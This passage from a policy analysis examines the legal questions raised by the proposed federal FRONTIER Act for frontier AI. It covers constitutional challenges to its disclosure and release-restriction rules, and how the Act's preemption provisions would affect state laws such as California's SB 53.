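In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the defendants had a right to a jury. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by having the Attorney General, or in some cases a state attorney general, sue for penalties in court. This is slower than letting the Under Secretary fine companies herself, but the penalties are much less likely to be struck down.

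A company could still argue that the law did not give it fair notice of what it had to do. This argument would be strongest against the duty to report a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. A judge might refuse to fine a company that had reasonably decided an agent's brief and harmless disobedience did not count. A regulation with examples would give companies better notice, if Congress let the Under Secretary write one.

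### Making companies publish what they know

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its product, but more suspicious of rules that make it give an opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 decisions from the federal appeals court for the western states would help a developer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that having to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk similarly forces it to state a controversial opinion, perhaps that its product might help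 kill people.

The government would reply that the California laws concerned lawful speech, while the FRONTIER Act concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2019 the same appeals court let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. Test results, security measures and incident dates are also closer to facts than to opinions. Most of the act's disclosure rules would probably survive.

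The bill's main legal weakness is the duty to publish a justification after a significant change to a safety plan, because it requires companies to make an argument as well as state facts. Congress could let companies send the justification to the Under Secretary confidentially and publish only a description of the change. Confidential reports interfere less with speech, though they would give the public less information. The bill already allows redactions, which makes the duties to publish easier to defend.

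### Limits on releasing a model

A developer could also argue that an order against releasing a model is a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. Section 8 would fail that requirement, because the developer would have to wait weeks and then bring the case itself.

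It is uncertain whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption software, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, because nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. Chatbot answers look more like speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit, declined to hold that they are. Users could also claim a right to receive the answers.

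The government's best argument is that section 8 regulates what a model can do, not what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted a similar distinction when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Section 8 would still have to serve an important purpose without limiting much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important purpose. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied a similar standard to the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and upheld the law on national security grounds.

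The second part depends on what the order restricts. A ban on one dangerous use, such as writing code to attack power stations, would be much easier to defend than a ban on a whole chatbot. The bill helps the government's case by excluding risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, so the Secretary could not suspend a model for repeating a chemistry textbook. Requiring the narrowest effective order would help further.

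Open weights would be the hardest case for the courts. A narrow restriction might not work, because people could remove it from their own copies. The Secretary might therefore have to stop the release altogether. Researchers who publish weights also have a better claim to be sharing knowledge than a company that sells access to a chatbot. If Congress required advance notice of an open release, it could let the Secretary ask a judge for an order before the release date. The government would then have to prove its case first, which is close to the procedure in *Freedman*. The weights would stay private while the judge decided.

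## What happens to state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could leave those laws alone, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or override them. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. If a federal act doesn't address preemption, a state law usually stands unless a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs what Congress intended.

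Proposals for new federal powers often also limit state AI laws, as a compromise between lawmakers who want federal rules and lawmakers who want preemption. Preemption alone failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Rep. Obernolte had supported that moratorium, which LawAI describes as replacing state laws with "essentially nothing". In the June 2026 draft, he accepted federal duties for developers, and Rep. Trahan accepted a shorter and narrower freeze on state AI laws.

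### The December 2025 order

President Trump had already tried to limit state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That money is what remains of a $42.5 billion programme after states have paid for building networks.

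An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike it down. One of its arguments is that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the farms were in other states. Like the pork ban, California's AI law treats in-state and out-of-state companies the same.

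The administration's campaign had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had objected to the Federal Communications Commission's separate attempt to preempt state AI laws. An act of Congress would give the administration a much stronger legal basis for preemption.

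### What California requires now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties are these:

- A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls this the core requirement.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model.
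- Every frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days.
- Large developers must send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
- Frontier developers may not punish employees who report serious dangers, and large ones must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

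California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the state's AI law. The law also includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. From 2027, the state's technology department must report each year on whether the law's thresholds need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The federal proposals would affect these provisions differently:

| SB 53 provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal minimum (November revision, SAFE AI Act) |
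|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Survives where stricter |
| Release report | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked | Survives where stricter |
| Incident report | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked | Adds little to a 72-hour federal limit |
| Summary of internal risks | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Unclear if it only duplicates a federal report |
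| Whistleblower protection | Disputed | Survives | Survives where stricter |
| CalCompute and yearly review of thresholds | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The entries for the July text assume that courts would read its preemption clause as the sponsors intend.

### The three-year freeze

The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' explanation. The sponsors also expected the draft to block a California law that makes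 developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on content watermarks.

Development and use are hard to separate. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that regulates what companies offer the public but requires them to change how they train a model. SB 53's incident reports raise the same problem. A report of the theft of an unreleased model would concern development, but a report of a released model attacking a hospital would arguably concern use.

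The freeze would end after three years, along with the federal transparency and auditing duties. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it, so California could probably start enforcing SB 53 again without passing a new law.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill would limit the states more narrowly but permanently. Under section 9 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, no state or city could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. California's law on training data would survive, because it does not concern catastrophes. States could also keep:

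- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI
- laws protecting children from AI systems
- rules on what state governments buy and use

The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53 is not a new obligation because the state enacted it before the federal act. A developer would reply that section 9 forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them. The sponsors clearly want to displace the existing laws, since the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three as targets. But a judge would start with the text, and "new" has little purpose if the clause also covers old duties. Congress could settle the question by deleting the word.

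Section 9 would also take effect immediately, while many federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 April 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, but large developers would have until 1 April 2028 to publish a federal framework. The Under Secretary would have until 28 September 2027 to open a channel for incident reports. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but for up to a year nobody could penalise them under SB 53 or the federal act for breaking their own safety promises.

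The incident-reporting clause applies to much more than frontier models. It would block state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". Suppose a state wanted the developer of a small therapy chatbot to report failures of its suicide safeguards. Under the exception for minors, the state could require these reports for children, but perhaps not for adults. The FRONTIER Act would not require them either, because the model is too small. Congress could avoid this gap by limiting the clause to frontier models.

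A state might still be able to ban a model even if it can no longer require a safety report on it. Section 9 blocks state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports, but it does not clearly forbid a ban on releasing a model that can help make a pathogen. The developer could argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal test, which weighs a model's benefits against its risks, but the outcome is uncertain.

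### A minimum that states may exceed

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's November revision would replace section 9 with what her office calls "floor preemption", meaning state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force. The SAFE AI Act outline would also make federal law a minimum.

Under this approach, much depends on how Congress defines "more protective". SB 53 is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and stronger in others. It allows 15 days for incident reports, while the federal limit is 72 hours. But California would require a safety framework from a company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years. The July bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. If the revision keeps the July thresholds, SB 53 would protect the public better from this company but less well from a start-up with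 low revenue and very high spending.

A court could compare the state and federal laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Federal medical privacy rules offer a model for the second method. They override a contrary state law unless it is "more stringent", and a regulation lists what qualifies, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. An AI bill could include a similar list, perhaps of state laws that set shorter deadlines, cover more companies or give employees stronger protection.

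### State attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own standards but let them help enforce the federal ones. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, risk summaries and inspectors' assessments, and could then sue a developer for breaking the reporting or inspection rules. Any state could take part, including those with no frontier AI law.

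Before suing, the state would have to notify the US Attorney General if feasible, and the Attorney General could join the case. While a suit by the Attorney General was pending, the state could not sue the same company over the same violations. If the state had already sued, its case would stop while the Attorney General's went ahead.

Suppose Illinois sues a developer over a 30-day breach, which carries a maximum penalty of $30 million at $1 million a day. The US Attorney General then sues over the same breach and settles for $1 million in a binding judgment. The Illinois case would probably be over, because the bill guarantees that it will restart only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. This avoids punishing a company twice, but it also lets an administration protect a company it likes. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the state object to a settlement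 before a judge approves it. Under SB 53, the US Attorney General cannot take over California's case in this way.

State attorneys general could not enforce emergency orders, because only the US Attorney General could go to court over those.

### The case for one standard

A developer usually sells the same model throughout the country, so a state rule on how to train or test it affects people in every other state. Lawfare contrasts this with a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, which affects only that district. Ball's draft statute makes the same division, setting uniform national rules for developers and leaving states to control uses. The effect on other states is probably the best argument for preemption, because people in Ohio cannot vote for the California legislators whose rules affect them.

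According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposes that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A federal regulator could use classified information about weapons, which a state office generally could not.

The argument about cost is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure based on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few concern frontier models, so the estimate is of little use for judging what SB 53 costs.

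The frontier laws are also similar enough for a company to meet most of them with one set of procedures. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the laws that passed mostly reflect what the industry already does. Other states could still add conflicting requirements, and a federal minimum would not prevent that.

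### The case for keeping state laws

State laws are a backup if the federal regulator fails. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks declared that many state laws against predatory lending no longer applied to those banks, and it did little to replace them in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. The state laws could have stopped some abusive loans, though they would not have prevented the crisis. Congress responded in 2010 by narrowing the preemption of state laws and making much of the new federal consumer protection law a minimum that states could exceed.

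Commerce's testing centre is small and has no permanent head, so a similar failure is quite possible. Section 9 would still block the states even if the Under Secretary wrote weak rules or missed her deadlines by years.

A court could also strike down a federal duty and leave the preemption clause in force. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review. Most of the FRONTIER Act would probably survive, but Congress could remove this risk by letting states enforce their own version of any duty that a court strikes down.

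Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake". ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI and the Tech Oversight Project objected too. The September letter to Senate leaders from ARI and other groups also asked for a federal minimum that would preserve states' right to go further. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

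The sides are less fixed than this suggests. Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act despite its preemption clause, but also signed the September letter. ARI's own plan for a federal framework includes narrow, conditional preemption. CCIA wants a single national standard, but was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

A federal minimum would be safer while the new regulator is untested, but it would give the industry little of the uniformity it wants, and Obernolte has not endorsed it. As a compromise, Congress could let each state duty lapse only after Commerce shows that an equally strict federal duty is in force, and revive the state duty if Commerce stops enforcing the federal one. SB 53 already contains a limited version of this. It allows California's emergency office to let developers meet the state's incident-reporting rule by complying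 with a federal one that is at least roughly as strict.
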